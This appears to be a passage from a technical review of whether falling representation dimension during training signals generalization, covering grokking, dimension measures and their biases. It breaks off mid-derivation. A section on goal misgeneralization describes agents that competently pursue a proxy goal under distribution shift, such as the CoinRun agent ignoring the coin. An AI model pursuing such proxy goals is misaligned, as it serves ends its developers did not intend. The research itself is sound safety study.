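# Representation Compression During Training as a Signal of Generalization or Memorization

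## Representations, memorization and generalization

A neural network processes an input, such as the pixels of an image, through a series of layers. The input enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using many adjustable numbers called weights, applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers in that list are the layer's activations, and the whole list is the layer's representation of the input. If a layer produces 512 numbers, each representation is a point in a space with 512 axes. The points for many inputs rarely fill this space, and may lie close to a plane or a curve. A dimension measure is any number that estimates how many directions the points use.

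Training sets a network's weights in steps. At each step, an algorithm runs examples through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows with the error of the outputs) and shifts the weights a little in the direction that lowers it. A run can take thousands or millions of steps, and engineers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Each checkpoint is a working network, so researchers can feed it inputs, collect the representations and compute a dimension measure. Doing this for every checkpoint gives a curve over the course of training, and a fall in that curve is representation compression. Some researchers have found such falls when a network stops memorizing its examples and begins to generalize. If this link is reliable, researchers could use the curve during training to tell whether a network is memorizing or generalizing.

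### What the training loss leaves open

Developers usually split their data into a training set, from which the network learns, and a test set (or validation set), which they hold back to measure how it performs on examples it has not seen. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) sets out the standard theory behind this practice, which assumes that training examples and new examples are independent draws from one unknown distribution. A model's empirical error is the share of the training sample it gets wrong, and its true risk is the probability that it gets a new draw wrong. The difference between the two is the generalization gap. Only the empirical error can be computed from the training data, and many models can fit the same sample perfectly but behave differently on other examples.

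In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) show how wide the gap between training and test accuracy can get. They trained an image classifier with about 1.65 million weights on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. With the true labels, it reached 100% accuracy on the training images and 85.75% on the test images. They then gave the training images random labels, which left no pattern connecting image to label, and trained the same network again. It still reached 100% training accuracy, but its test accuracy was 9.78%, about what guessing achieves with ten classes. Fitting the random labels took longer by only a small constant factor. Training loss fell to about zero in both runs, so it would not have shown on its own which run generalized.

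Memorization means fitting training examples in a way that does not carry over to unseen examples. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gives a version that one can compute for a single example. For a learning algorithm $A$, a data set $S$ and its $i$-th example $(x_i, y_i)$,

$$\text{mem}(A,S,i) = \Pr_{h \sim A(S)}[h(x_i)=y_i] - \Pr_{h \sim A(S^{\setminus i})}[h(x_i)=y_i]$$

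where $h$ is the trained model and $S^{\setminus i}$ is the data set without that example. The value is high when the model gets the label right after training on it and would probably have got it wrong otherwise. For a random label among ten classes it is about 0.9, since the trained network fits the label and a network that never saw it has one chance in ten. On average over examples and data sets, the value equals the expected generalization gap.

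A model's output alone is not enough to tell whether it has memorized or generalized. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) point out in *How much do language models memorize?* that a language model can give the answer to a sum it has never seen. They therefore define unintended memorization as the information a model holds about its particular data set beyond what it has learned about the process that generated the data.

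Memorization and generalization can also occur together. Real data have a long tail of rare cases, and a learner that has seen a rare kind of bird only once can recognize the next one only by remembering the first. Feldman considers a data set of 50,000 draws from a long-tailed distribution over 50,000 items. About 17% of the draws are items that occur only once, and a learner that fails to fit them is about 7 percentage points less accurate than the best possible learner. These labels count as memorized under the formula above, even though remembering them helps with new cases. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep learning* adds that storing an exception separately, such as a penguin among birds, can keep it from distorting the general rule. The idea that a network first memorizes and then generalizes therefore fits small artificial tasks best. Large models do both at once,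 and a drop in dimension could in principle come from losing useful exceptions.

### Familiar data and shifted data

A test set drawn from the same source as the training set measures generalization within the training distribution. In use, a model may meet inputs that differ from its training data. This difference is called a distribution shift, and success on the training data does not guarantee success after it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of the weights can both score well in training and still differ at test time. Which setting a training run reaches depends on the inductive biases of the architecture and the training algorithm, and partly on chance, such as the random initial weights.

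In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, to label strings of parentheses as true or false. In the training data, every true string had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and also nested properly, while every false string failed both conditions. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of the same kind, so this test did not reveal how they differed. The differences appeared on strings such as "())(", where the counts match but the nesting is broken. One group of networks accepted nearly all of these strings, consistent with the counting rule, and another rejected most of them, consistent with the nesting rule. A small third group relied only on the first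 symbol.

The shift that matters often breaks a spurious correlation in the training data. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) describes models trained on data in which particular symbols were paired with particular roles. When the test prompts reversed those pairings, models trained on the strongest pairing with a vocabulary of 100 symbols failed, while models trained with a larger vocabulary handled the reversal.

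A preference for simple solutions may not lead a network to the right rule. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with its data. Within the training distribution, the standard guarantee holds, and the number of examples the learner needs grows with the length of the rule. The guarantee doesn't extend outside that distribution, where the shortest rule may be a shortcut. For instance, a model that works through a problem in steps can learn to copy an intermediate value that happened to equal the final answer throughout training. So even if a low-dimensional representation is a sign of a simple solution, that solution may be wrong outside the training distribution.

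### Grokking: addition modulo 97

Much of the evidence on compression comes from addition modulo 97, a task small enough to write out in full. It works like addition on a clock with 97 hours. Two numbers between 0 and 96 are added, and 97 is subtracted if the total is 97 or more, so 60 + 50 gives 13. The experimenter trains a network on a random part of the 9,409 ordered pairs (97 × 97) and tests it on the rest. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol, with no indication that 13 comes after 12. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, compare the task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku.

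Power et al. (2022) found that a network could fit its training equations almost perfectly, keep failing on the others for a very long time, and then improve quite suddenly to near-perfect accuracy. They called this grokking. In their best-known example, division modulo 97 with half of the equations in the training set, training accuracy was close to perfect in under 1,000 steps, but validation accuracy took nearly a million to catch up. Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, report a shorter delay for addition modulo 97. They trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the pairs, in 30 runs with different random starting weights. Every run fitted its training pairs within 250 steps. They define the grokking onset as the first step at which test accuracy reaches 95%. It came between steps 6,500 and 21,000 in 29 of the runs, and the remaining run never reached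 it within the 25,000 steps allowed.

The delay depends on the amount of training data and the settings of the training algorithm. Power and colleagues saw it mainly when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network could generalize. With more data, training and validation accuracy tended to rise together. On a related task, composing permutations, they trained on about 25–30% of the data and found that removing one percentage point lengthened the median time to generalization by 40–50%. The network never generalized on some operations, even with 95% of the table in the training set. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) found that, depending on learning rates and weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero), networks generalized promptly, generalized late, memorized without generalizing, or failed even to memorize.

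Grokking is useful for studying compression because it separates memorization from generalization, which usually overlap. An early and a late checkpoint of one run have the same architecture and the same near-perfect training accuracy, but only the late one generalizes. However, the held-out pairs come from the same table as the training pairs, so the basic experiment tests generalization only within the training distribution.

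### Goal misgeneralization

For AI safety, the worrying shifts are those that leave a system competent but pursuing the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The researchers trained an agent by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still dodging obstacles skillfully.

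Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that fitted the training reward but was not the intended one. Here, "run to the right" is a proxy goal because it earned the same reward as "get the coin" for as long as the two coincided. An agent that got stuck or fell to an enemy would show a failure of capability instead, which is less alarming because the agent does little beyond failing. The reward itself was correct, a point Shah and colleagues stress in their broader definition, which also covers systems trained without reinforcement learning and does not require that the system have a desire or an internal picture of its goal. One of their examples is a language model prompted with ten worked dialogues. In each dialogue, the model had to ask for the values of two unknowns before evaluating an expression. It then asked "What's 6?" when given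 "6 + 2", which has no unknowns.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes the shift behind goal misgeneralization as a move from training situations that mostly fail to distinguish the proxy goal from the true one to later situations that mostly do. The danger is greatest when almost no training situations distinguish the two goals. Adding a few that do can make a large difference. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. But a developer can only add such situations after thinking of the proxy, and an environment richer than CoinRun may have a great many proxies.

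### Three strengths of one claim

Claims about compression and generalization differ in strength and need different kinds of evidence. The weakest is that compression accompanies generalization, which can be tested by measuring both during the same training runs. In *Relating Regularization and Generalization through the Intrinsic Dimension of Activations*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2022) start from the intuition that if two models have similar training performance, the one with simpler representations should generalize better. They report that intrinsic dimension in the last layer drops as small transformers grok modular division. *Grokking From Abstraction to Intelligence* (2026) also argues that generalization coincides with a compression-like simplification of internal representations. The intuition that simpler models generalize better is unproven. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue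 that no theorem connects the simplicity of an individual model, as opposed to a class of models, with generalization.

A stronger claim is that compression predicts generalization. To support this claim, compression must appear before test accuracy rises and be absent in runs where test accuracy never rises, which serve as negative controls. *ILDR* (2026) attempts this kind of early detection, using the geometry of representations to predict grokking.

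The strongest claim is that compression causes generalization. *How to Tame Grokking* (2026) offers this as a hypothesis, suggesting that the geometry of representations may play a mechanistic role in grokking. If so, controlling the geometry should change when grokking occurs. Testing this requires an intervention. Mehendale and Chopra intervened on the weights, forcing some weight matrices to low rank during training, and concluded that compression is "a signature of grokking rather than its cause". Their result concerns weight-rank compression, a fall in the effective rank of a weight matrix, which is related to but distinct from the compression of representations.

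A signal can predict how a network will generalize without causing it to generalize that way. In the parentheses experiment, Li and colleagues could tell from attention patterns (records of which parts of the input a network draws on) whether a network would follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. But when they disabled the components that produced these patterns, they found that some had been working against the rule. A dimension measure might likewise be a good warning sign but have no causal role.

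To be useful for safety, compression would also have to show how a network will generalize. Knowing that the CoinRun agent had found a general solution would have offered little reassurance, since running to the right is a general solution on the training levels. The attention patterns that Li and colleagues found show that a network's internals on familiar data can carry information about its behaviour on unfamiliar data, but those patterns were specific to a task whose two candidate rules the researchers had designed. A dimension measure reduces all the representations to one number, and it is far from obvious that two competing goals would produce different values.

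A dimension measure is attractive mostly because it is practical. It needs only inputs and the activations they produce, so one can compute it at every checkpoint without knowing the correct answers. Test accuracy, by contrast, requires labelled examples, and measuring it under a shift requires examples of the right shift, which a developer lacks when nobody has thought of the proxy goal. In *RankMe*, Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) tested such a measure on image networks trained without labels. Their measure, an effective rank computed on representations, needs no labels, extra training or tuning, and about 25,600 images are enough for an accurate estimate. They used it to choose training settings almost as well as a search that relied on labels, including for data sets the networks had not been trained on. In their experiments, however, networks with higher rank tended to perform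 better.

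## How the dimension of a representation is measured

Most dimension measures start by computing the same list of variances from a batch of inputs, but differ in how they reduce that list to one number. Intrinsic dimension is instead estimated from the distances between neighbouring points, and some other measures also require the class of each input. The choice of measure matters because one can rise while another falls on the same network.

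### From a batch of inputs to a spectrum

The researcher first runs $M$ inputs through a checkpoint and records one layer's output. If the layer has $d$ neurons (units that each produce one activation), the result is a table $F$ with $M$ rows and $d$ columns, one representation per row. For image classifiers, *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues, 2026) uses the last layer before the classification step. A language model has a representation for every token (a word or part of a word), so the researcher must also choose a position in the text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses the last token of each of 15,000 sequences per checkpoint, because that token's representation draws on all the text before it.

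The next step is centring, which subtracts from each column its mean, so that the cloud of points sits around the origin. The covariance matrix of the centred table is

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{M} F^\top F$$

The diagonal entries of the covariance matrix are the variances of individual neurons, and the other entries measure how much two neurons vary together. The matrix's eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \ge \lambda_2 \ge \dots$, together called the spectrum, are also variances, but along directions that may combine many neurons. The first is the variance along the direction in which the activations vary most. Each later one is the largest variance along any direction perpendicular to all the earlier directions.

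A layer with two neurons might represent four inputs as (7, 7), (3, 3), (6, 4) and (4, 6). Subtracting the mean, (5, 5), leaves (2, 2), (−2, −2), (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both neurons have a variance of 2.5 and their covariance is 1.5, so the covariance matrix has eigenvalues 4 and 1. Most of the variance lies along the diagonal on which both neurons rise and fall together. Dividing each eigenvalue by their sum gives its share of the variance, $p_i$, which is 0.8 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

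### From a spectrum to one number

The participation ratio is the squared sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares:

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The participation ratio is 1/(0.64 + 0.04), or 1.47, for the two-neuron example. If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, it is $D$. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a soft count. The ordinary rank of a matrix counts every eigenvalue above zero, so a small amount of noise in one new direction raises the rank by one but barely changes the participation ratio.

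Effective rank is the exponential of the entropy of a normalized spectrum:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, and taking its exponential converts it back into a number of directions. Two versions of this measure are called RankMe. Garrido and colleagues normalize the singular values of the table of representations, which for centred data are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. Li, Agrawal and colleagues normalize the eigenvalues themselves. Taking square roots makes the shares more equal, so the singular-value version is always at least as high.

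Suppose a layer's eigenvalue shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. Their squares add up to 0.52, so the participation ratio is 1/0.52, or 1.92. Their entropy is 0.94, so the effective rank is e^0.94, or 2.56. Using the square roots of the shares instead, normalized to 0.469, 0.177, 0.177 and 0.177, raises the effective rank to 3.58. The table also includes the stable rank, which is the total variance divided by the largest eigenvalue.

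| Measure | Shares 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | Four shares of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Stable rank | 1.43 | 4 |
| Participation ratio | 1.92 | 4 |
| Effective rank from eigenvalues | 2.56 | 4 |
| Effective rank from singular values | 3.58 | 4 |

If training moved a layer from the right-hand column to the left-hand one, its participation ratio would fall by more than half, but its effective rank from singular values would fall by only about a tenth. The measures can also move in opposite directions. A spectrum with four equal shares has a value of 4 on both the participation ratio and the effective rank from eigenvalues. A spectrum with one share of 0.5 and fifty shares of 0.01 has a participation ratio of 3.92 and an effective rank of 14.1, so a change from the first spectrum to the second would count as slight compression by participation ratio but large expansion by effective rank. This happens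 because the participation ratio depends mostly on the few largest eigenvalues, whereas effective rank also depends on the long tail of small ones.

The third common spectral measure, alpha-ReQ, describes how quickly the eigenvalues decay. It assumes that they follow a power law,

$$\lambda_i \propto i^{-\alpha}$$

With $\alpha = 1$ the tenth eigenvalue is a tenth of the first, and with $\alpha = 2$ it is a hundredth. A larger exponent means that fewer directions hold most of the variance, so representation compression appears as a rise in $\alpha$. To estimate $\alpha$, researchers plot the logarithm of each eigenvalue against the logarithm of its position and fit a straight line. The slope depends on which stretch of the spectrum they fit, so Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning*, leave out the first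 nine eigenvalues and the last tenth of the spectrum. The spectra they plot are nearly flat for most of their length and then drop sharply, so a straight line fits them poorly. Garrido and colleagues note that the power law breaks down when representations have collapsed onto a few directions, which is a problem for a measure of compression.

### Curved sheets and neighbour distances

Spectral measures count the straight directions that a cloud of points extends along, so they overstate the dimension of a curved set. The standard illustration is the Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. It extends in three directions, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2. The gap can be much larger. Consider the closed curve

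$$(\cos t, \sin t, \cos 2t, \sin 2t, \dots, \cos 50t, \sin 50t)$$

A single number, $t$, determines each point, so the intrinsic dimension is 1. But if $t$ is evenly distributed, the variance is spread equally over 100 directions, so the participation ratio is 100. A network could therefore organize its inputs very simply, along one curve, without lowering the participation ratio.

The usual estimator of intrinsic dimension is TwoNN, which Facco, d'Errico and colleagues (2017), in *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information*, introduced. It uses only the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each point to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The volume of a ball in $d$ dimensions grows as the $d$-th power of its radius. If the density of points is roughly constant nearby, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to lie anywhere within the ball of radius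 $r_2$. The chance that it lies within half that radius is therefore $1/2^d$. More generally, for the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$,

$$\Pr(\mu > x) = x^{-d}$$

On a line, half of the points have a second-nearest neighbour more than twice as far away as the nearest. On a sheet a quarter do, and in ten dimensions only about one in a thousand. These fractions do not depend on the density of the points or the overall scale of the distances. Ratios of the second distance to the first that are close to 1 therefore indicate a high dimension.

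The dimension that makes a set of $N$ observed ratios most likely is $N / \sum_i \ln \mu_i$. For example, if four points have ratios of 1.15, 1.3, 1.6 and 3.1, the logarithms add up to 2.00 and the estimate is 4/2.00, or 2.0. Facco and colleagues instead plot $-\ln(1-F)$ against $\ln \mu$, where $F$ is the fraction of ratios no larger than $\mu$, and use the slope of a line fitted through the origin. This gives 2.8 for the same four points, leaving out the largest ratio because its $F$ is 1 and $\ln(1-F)$ is undefined. The two methods' estimates converge as points are added. With 2,500 points, the slope was 2.01 for the Swiss roll and 14.09 for a uniform 14-dimensional cube. For a 20-dimensional data set with many outliers, the estimate was only 6.05 because a few isolated points had very large ratios. Facco and colleagues then dropped the largest tenth of the ratios, which raised the estimate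 to 22.16.

Some data have no single intrinsic dimension. If a thread is attached to a sheet, one coordinate describes movement along the thread, but movement on the sheet takes two. Local intrinsic dimension assigns a value to each point $x$. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, call it the pointwise dimension and define it as

$$d(x) = \lim_{r \to 0} \frac{\ln P(x,r)}{\ln r}$$

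where $P(x,r)$ is the share of the data within distance $r$ of $x$. If halving a small radius cuts that share to a quarter, the local dimension is 2, and if it cuts the share to an eighth, the dimension is 3. An estimate from the distances $T_1, \dots, T_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours is

$$\hat d(x) = \left[\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \ln \frac{T_k(x)}{T_i(x)}\right]^{-1}$$

With $k = 2$, this estimate uses the same ratio as TwoNN. For the four points above, it gives values from 0.9 to 7.2. A larger $k$ makes the estimate steadier but covers a wider region, where curvature and changes in density distort it. Most studies of neural networks average the estimates over all points and report one number per layer.

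Intrinsic dimension and a count of directions can relate differently to a model's performance. Arputharaj and colleagues measured 260 trained vision models and compared each measure with the accuracy of a simple classifier fitted to the models' representations. On CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, the better models tended to have a lower intrinsic dimension (rank correlation with accuracy of −0.60) and a higher effective rank, as measured by RankMe (+0.24). The second correlation was weak, and it was no longer statistically significant when they divided RankMe by the width of the layer. Still, the two correlations had opposite signs, so a claim that lower dimension goes with better performance needs to name the measure.

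### Measures that use the labels

The measures above treat all variation among representations of cats alike, whether or not it helps to tell cats from dogs. They can also mix the spread within each class with the spread between classes. If the representations of images from ten classes collapsed to ten equally spaced points, one per class, the participation ratio over all images would be 9, although nothing would vary within a class. Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues avoid this mixing by computing the participation ratio for each class separately and averaging the results.

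Another set of measures comes from a framework called GLUE (Geometry Linked to Untangling Efficiency). It treats all the representations of one class, together with the region between them, as a single object. Two such objects are linearly separable if a flat boundary can divide them. GLUE projects the representations at random onto a space with fewer dimensions and checks whether the objects are still separable. The critical dimension, $N_{\text{crit}}$, is the smallest number of dimensions at which they stay separable with a probability of at least one half. A low value means the classes remain separable even after a random projection discards most of the dimensions.

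Three further quantities determine the critical dimension:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = \frac{P \cdot D_{\text{eff}}}{\Psi_{\text{eff}}\,(1 + R_{\text{eff}}^{-2})}$$

Here $P$ is the number of classes. The effective dimension $D_{\text{eff}}$ measures how many dimensions the variation within a class takes up, with more weight on the points that matter for the boundary. The effective radius $R_{\text{eff}}$ is the size of that variation relative to the class centre. The utility $\Psi_{\text{eff}}$, between 0 and 1, measures how efficiently compression within classes separates them. It falls when variation shrinks with no gain in separability, and approaches 0 when each class collapses to a point.

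With two classes, an effective dimension of 10, a radius of 1 and a utility of 0.9, the critical dimension is 20/1.8, or 11.1. It falls to 5.6 if only the effective dimension is halved, and to 4.4 if only the radius is halved. Classes can therefore become much easier to separate without any change in their effective dimensions.

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, apply the critical dimension to networks that grok, and Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues apply GLUE to image classifiers presented with new classes. The method's main practical drawback is that it needs labels, but it works on small samples. The image experiments used 50 points per class and one pair of classes at a time.

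### Activations and weights

Every formula based on a spectrum also works on a weight matrix $W$, with the eigenvalues of $W^\top W$ in place of those of the covariance matrix. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) reviews a line of research that uses only the shape of this spectrum to judge how well a layer has trained. Measuring the weights requires no inputs and describes what the layer could do to any input, whereas measuring activations describes what the network does with a particular set of inputs.

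Representation compression is related to weight-rank compression. If a weight matrix has rank 5, its outputs span at most five dimensions, whatever the inputs. But a full-rank matrix also produces points on a line if its inputs lie on a line, so representations can compress without the weights losing rank. A layer with low-rank weights can also have a high-dimensional representation, because the nonlinear function that follows the multiplication can bend a flat cloud of points into more dimensions, and a transformer adds each layer's output to its input, which may already span many.

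Hadfield proves bounds on the dimension of representations after they are multiplied by a layer's weights. The proof uses a dimension measure derived from TwoNN and assumes large random matrices with heavy-tailed spectra. With dimensions expressed as fractions of the layer's width, the result lies between the product of the representations' and weights' dimensions and the smaller of the two. For example, if the representations have dimension 0.5 and the weights 0.4, the result lies between 0.2 and 0.4. Trained networks are not random matrices, so the bounds are only a rough guide.

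Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues split a network into an encoder, which produces the last representation, and a readout, the final weight matrix that turns this representation into an answer. They then fit a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, to the encoder's representations. If the probe is more accurate than the network, the representation already contains what the task needs and the readout is failing to use it. Test accuracy can thus rise through changes in the readout alone, and no dimension measure on the encoder's activations would register those changes.

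### What changes a reading besides learning

The choice of layer can greatly change a dimension measure, regardless of what the network has learned. Brown and colleagues report the intrinsic dimension of the last layer and the peak, the highest value at any layer, which always came early in the network in their experiments. For their image classifiers, higher validation accuracy was associated with a lower last-layer value but a higher peak. The choice seems to matter less for trends over training in language models, since Li, Agrawal and colleagues found the same broad pattern of rises and falls in RankMe at intermediate layers as at the last one.

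The number of inputs matters because a small sample cannot reveal many directions. Chun and colleagues derive an approximate rule for the participation ratio. When the true value is $\gamma$ and the sample has $M$ inputs and $d$ neurons, the measured value satisfies

$$\frac{1}{\text{PR}_{\text{measured}}} \approx \frac{1}{M} + \frac{1}{d} + \frac{1}{\gamma}$$

If a layer has 1,000 neurons and the true dimension is 100, the measured dimension is about 90 with 10,000 inputs and about 48 with 100 inputs. The error is smaller when the true dimension is low. With the same 100 inputs, a true dimension of 20 is measured as about 16, so a fivefold fall during training, from 100 to 20, would look like a threefold fall, from 48 to 16. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation that pair an input or a neuron with itself, and their corrected estimator leaves those terms out. Adding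 inputs also reduces the bias, but a modular addition task has only a few thousand inputs in total.

Researchers must also choose which inputs to use. Training inputs show how the network arranges examples it has fitted, and held-out inputs show how it arranges new ones. These arrangements can differ if the network merely memorizes, so a fall in dimension on one set of inputs does not imply a fall on another. Brown and colleagues measure intrinsic dimension mainly on validation data. Li, Agrawal and colleagues test every language model on the same collection of web text, which need not resemble the model's training data.

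Multiplying every activation by the same constant changes none of the measures defined above. However, a count of directions whose variance exceeds a fixed threshold can grow just because a classifier's margins, the distances of its examples from the decision boundary, keep growing. Stretching a single direction affects all the spectral measures. If four directions have equal variance and a layer multiplies the activations along one of them by 2.65, their shares of the variance become 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, and the participation ratio drops from 4 to 1.92. The network has lost no information, because the next layer can undo the stretch by dividing. Omitting the centring step can have a similar effect. If the same four directions each have variance 1 and the cloud's centre lies 3 units from the origin along one of them, that direction contributes 10 instead of 1, and the participation ratio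 falls to 1.64.

Noise raises the participation ratio because it adds a little variance in every direction. In *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), each representation is an average over the contexts in which a token appears, so some random error remains. The variance that produces this error differed by a factor of 700 between training runs. To remove the bias, the study split the contexts into two halves and computed the ratio from the covariance between the halves, where independent errors cancel on average.

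TwoNN can underestimate or overestimate the dimension, depending on the data. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) treats its estimates as lower bounds because finite samples bias them downwards, and Schulte and Rügamer show that this shortfall grows drastically as the true dimension rises. Noise can cause large overestimates. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) tested the estimator on 500 slightly noisy points from spheres of known dimension in a 32-dimensional space. The estimate for a true dimension of 1 was 18.7, and the study drew no conclusions from its intrinsic-dimension measurements. Adding data can make this worse, because neighbours move closer together until the distances between them reflect mostly noise. When Facco and colleagues added slight noise to a flat sheet of 50,000 points, subsets of about 1,000 points gave the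 correct value of 2, and larger subsets gave higher values. They recommend repeating the estimate on subsets of different sizes and looking for a range where it stays constant.

TwoNN also fails on very regular data. *IdEst* (2026) places points at equal intervals along a helix, a one-dimensional curve. Each point's two nearest neighbours are then at nearly the same distance, so the ratio of the two distances is close to 1, and the TwoNN estimate grows without limit as points are added. This is a concern for modular addition, where the inputs form a complete and regular table. A network that arranged the numbers evenly around a circle would have found a simple structure, but its estimated dimension might be high.

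Even without such problems, the estimate is noisy. Arputharaj and colleagues found that TwoNN estimates typically varied by 7.6% from one batch of images to another, so a drop of a few per cent between two checkpoints may be noise.

### Why estimated dimension can rise across layers

Many studies have found that estimated intrinsic dimension rises in the early layers of a network and falls in the later ones. Schulte and Rügamer prove that the true local intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next if the layer is a Lipschitz map, as nearly all standard layers are. A Lipschitz map can stretch the distance between two points only by a limited factor, so it cannot spread a line out into a sheet. The estimates rise anyway, both in image classifiers and in three language models with about seven or eight billion weights each. In an image classifier, they rose even for the images of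 a single class, so a mixture of classes with different dimensions does not explain the pattern.

One explanation, set out in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023), is that stretching the data can change its estimated dimension without changing its true dimension. If 500 points are scattered over a strip 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide, neighbouring points are about 2 units apart along the strip. The width hardly affects the distances between them, so the estimated dimension is close to 1. If the next layer rescales the strip into a square, the estimate rises to about 2, although the true dimension was 2 throughout.

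Researchers disagree about whether the estimates are still useful. Brown and colleagues knew of the problem and attributed it to estimator error. They argued that the estimates still measure the complexity of a representation, and that their analysis needed only consistent trends and comparisons. Schulte and Rügamer reply that a constant bias could not turn a falling curve into a rising one, so the estimates do not track the true dimension even in relative terms.

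However, their theorem compares successive layers of one network, while most research on grokking compares the same layer at successive checkpoints. Each checkpoint maps the same inputs differently, so the true dimension may rise or fall during training. In modular addition, though, the number of possible inputs is finite, so the representations are separate points and the limit that defines local intrinsic dimension is 0 at every checkpoint. Brown and colleagues observed a drop in estimated dimension during grokking on modular division, a similar task. That drop must therefore come from a change in the pattern of distances between neighbouring points. Such a change may well accompany generalization, but calling it a loss of dimensions is an interpretation.

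## Why memorized data should need more dimensions than a shared rule

A network that has learned a rule can treat many examples alike, but one that has memorized random labels has to tell every example apart. Three arguments make this intuition more precise, based on the length of the shortest description of the data, the speed at which gradient descent learns different patterns, and the tendency of training to favour low-rank weight matrices. None of them is directly about the dimension of activations, which has both risen and fallen in experiments with deliberately wrong labels.

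### Description length

The description length of a set of labels is the number of bits in the shortest message that reproduces them. The full table for addition modulo 97 has 9,409 answers of about 6.6 bits each, or about 62,000 bits in total, but a single line of code can generate the whole table. If the answers were random, no message could be much shorter than the table, and a network that fitted them would have to store all that information in its weights.

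*Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2018) measured this difference on MNIST, a collection of images of handwritten digits. The experiment restricted the weights to a randomly chosen subspace during training, and enlarged it until the network reached 90% of its usual performance. A fully connected network needed 750 dimensions with the true labels and 190,000 with random labels on 50,000 images, or 3.8 dimensions per random label.

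These are dimensions of weight space, and the number needed depends on the architecture as well as the data. When the pixels of every image were scrambled in the same way, the fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, but a convolutional network, which is built to look for patterns among neighbouring pixels, went from 290 to 1,400. The rule linking images to digits was as regular as before, but it was harder to express in the convolutional network and so took a longer description.

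Other measures of a whole model's complexity also tend to be higher when the model memorizes. *Effective dimension of machine learning models* (2021) randomized the labels of MNIST and CIFAR-10 in steps of 20 percentage points, and its complexity measure rose along with the generalization error. *Conceptual capacity and effective complexity of neural networks* (2021) compared true with random labels for two architectures on the same two data sets, and the network trained on true labels was simpler every time. *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023) estimated how many separate linear functions are needed to imitate a network. This number fell between memorization and generalization on three small tasks, including addition modulo 31. However, the untrained network was also close to linear, so a low number alone does not show that a network has learned anything.

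The readout divides the representations with flat boundaries. Suppose that $P$ points, in no special arrangement, receive random binary labels. A 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover implies that the space needs about $P/2$ dimensions for a flat boundary to have an even chance of separating the two groups. For 50,000 images, that is 25,000 dimensions, but one dimension is enough if a rule already places the two groups on opposite sides of a boundary.

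This calculation assumes that the points' positions are unrelated to their labels. During training, though, the earlier layers can move the points until all the examples with the same random label sit together. If a network did this perfectly for every class, the participation ratio of its last layer could be as low as with true labels. The description-length argument therefore implies that a network must store more information to memorize, but not that any particular layer will have a high dimension.

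### Strong modes and weak modes

The second argument is about why a network should learn shared patterns first. It comes from deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between layers. Together, the layers only multiply the input by one matrix, but the error still plateaus and drops suddenly during training, and the equations that describe training can be solved exactly in some cases.

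Lampinen and Ganguli (2018), in *An analytic theory of generalization dynamics and transfer learning*, split the relationship between inputs and target outputs into modes. Each mode links one direction of the input to one direction of the output, and has a strength $\hat s$ in the training data. If the network starts with a small strength $\epsilon$ in every mode, its strength after time $t$ is

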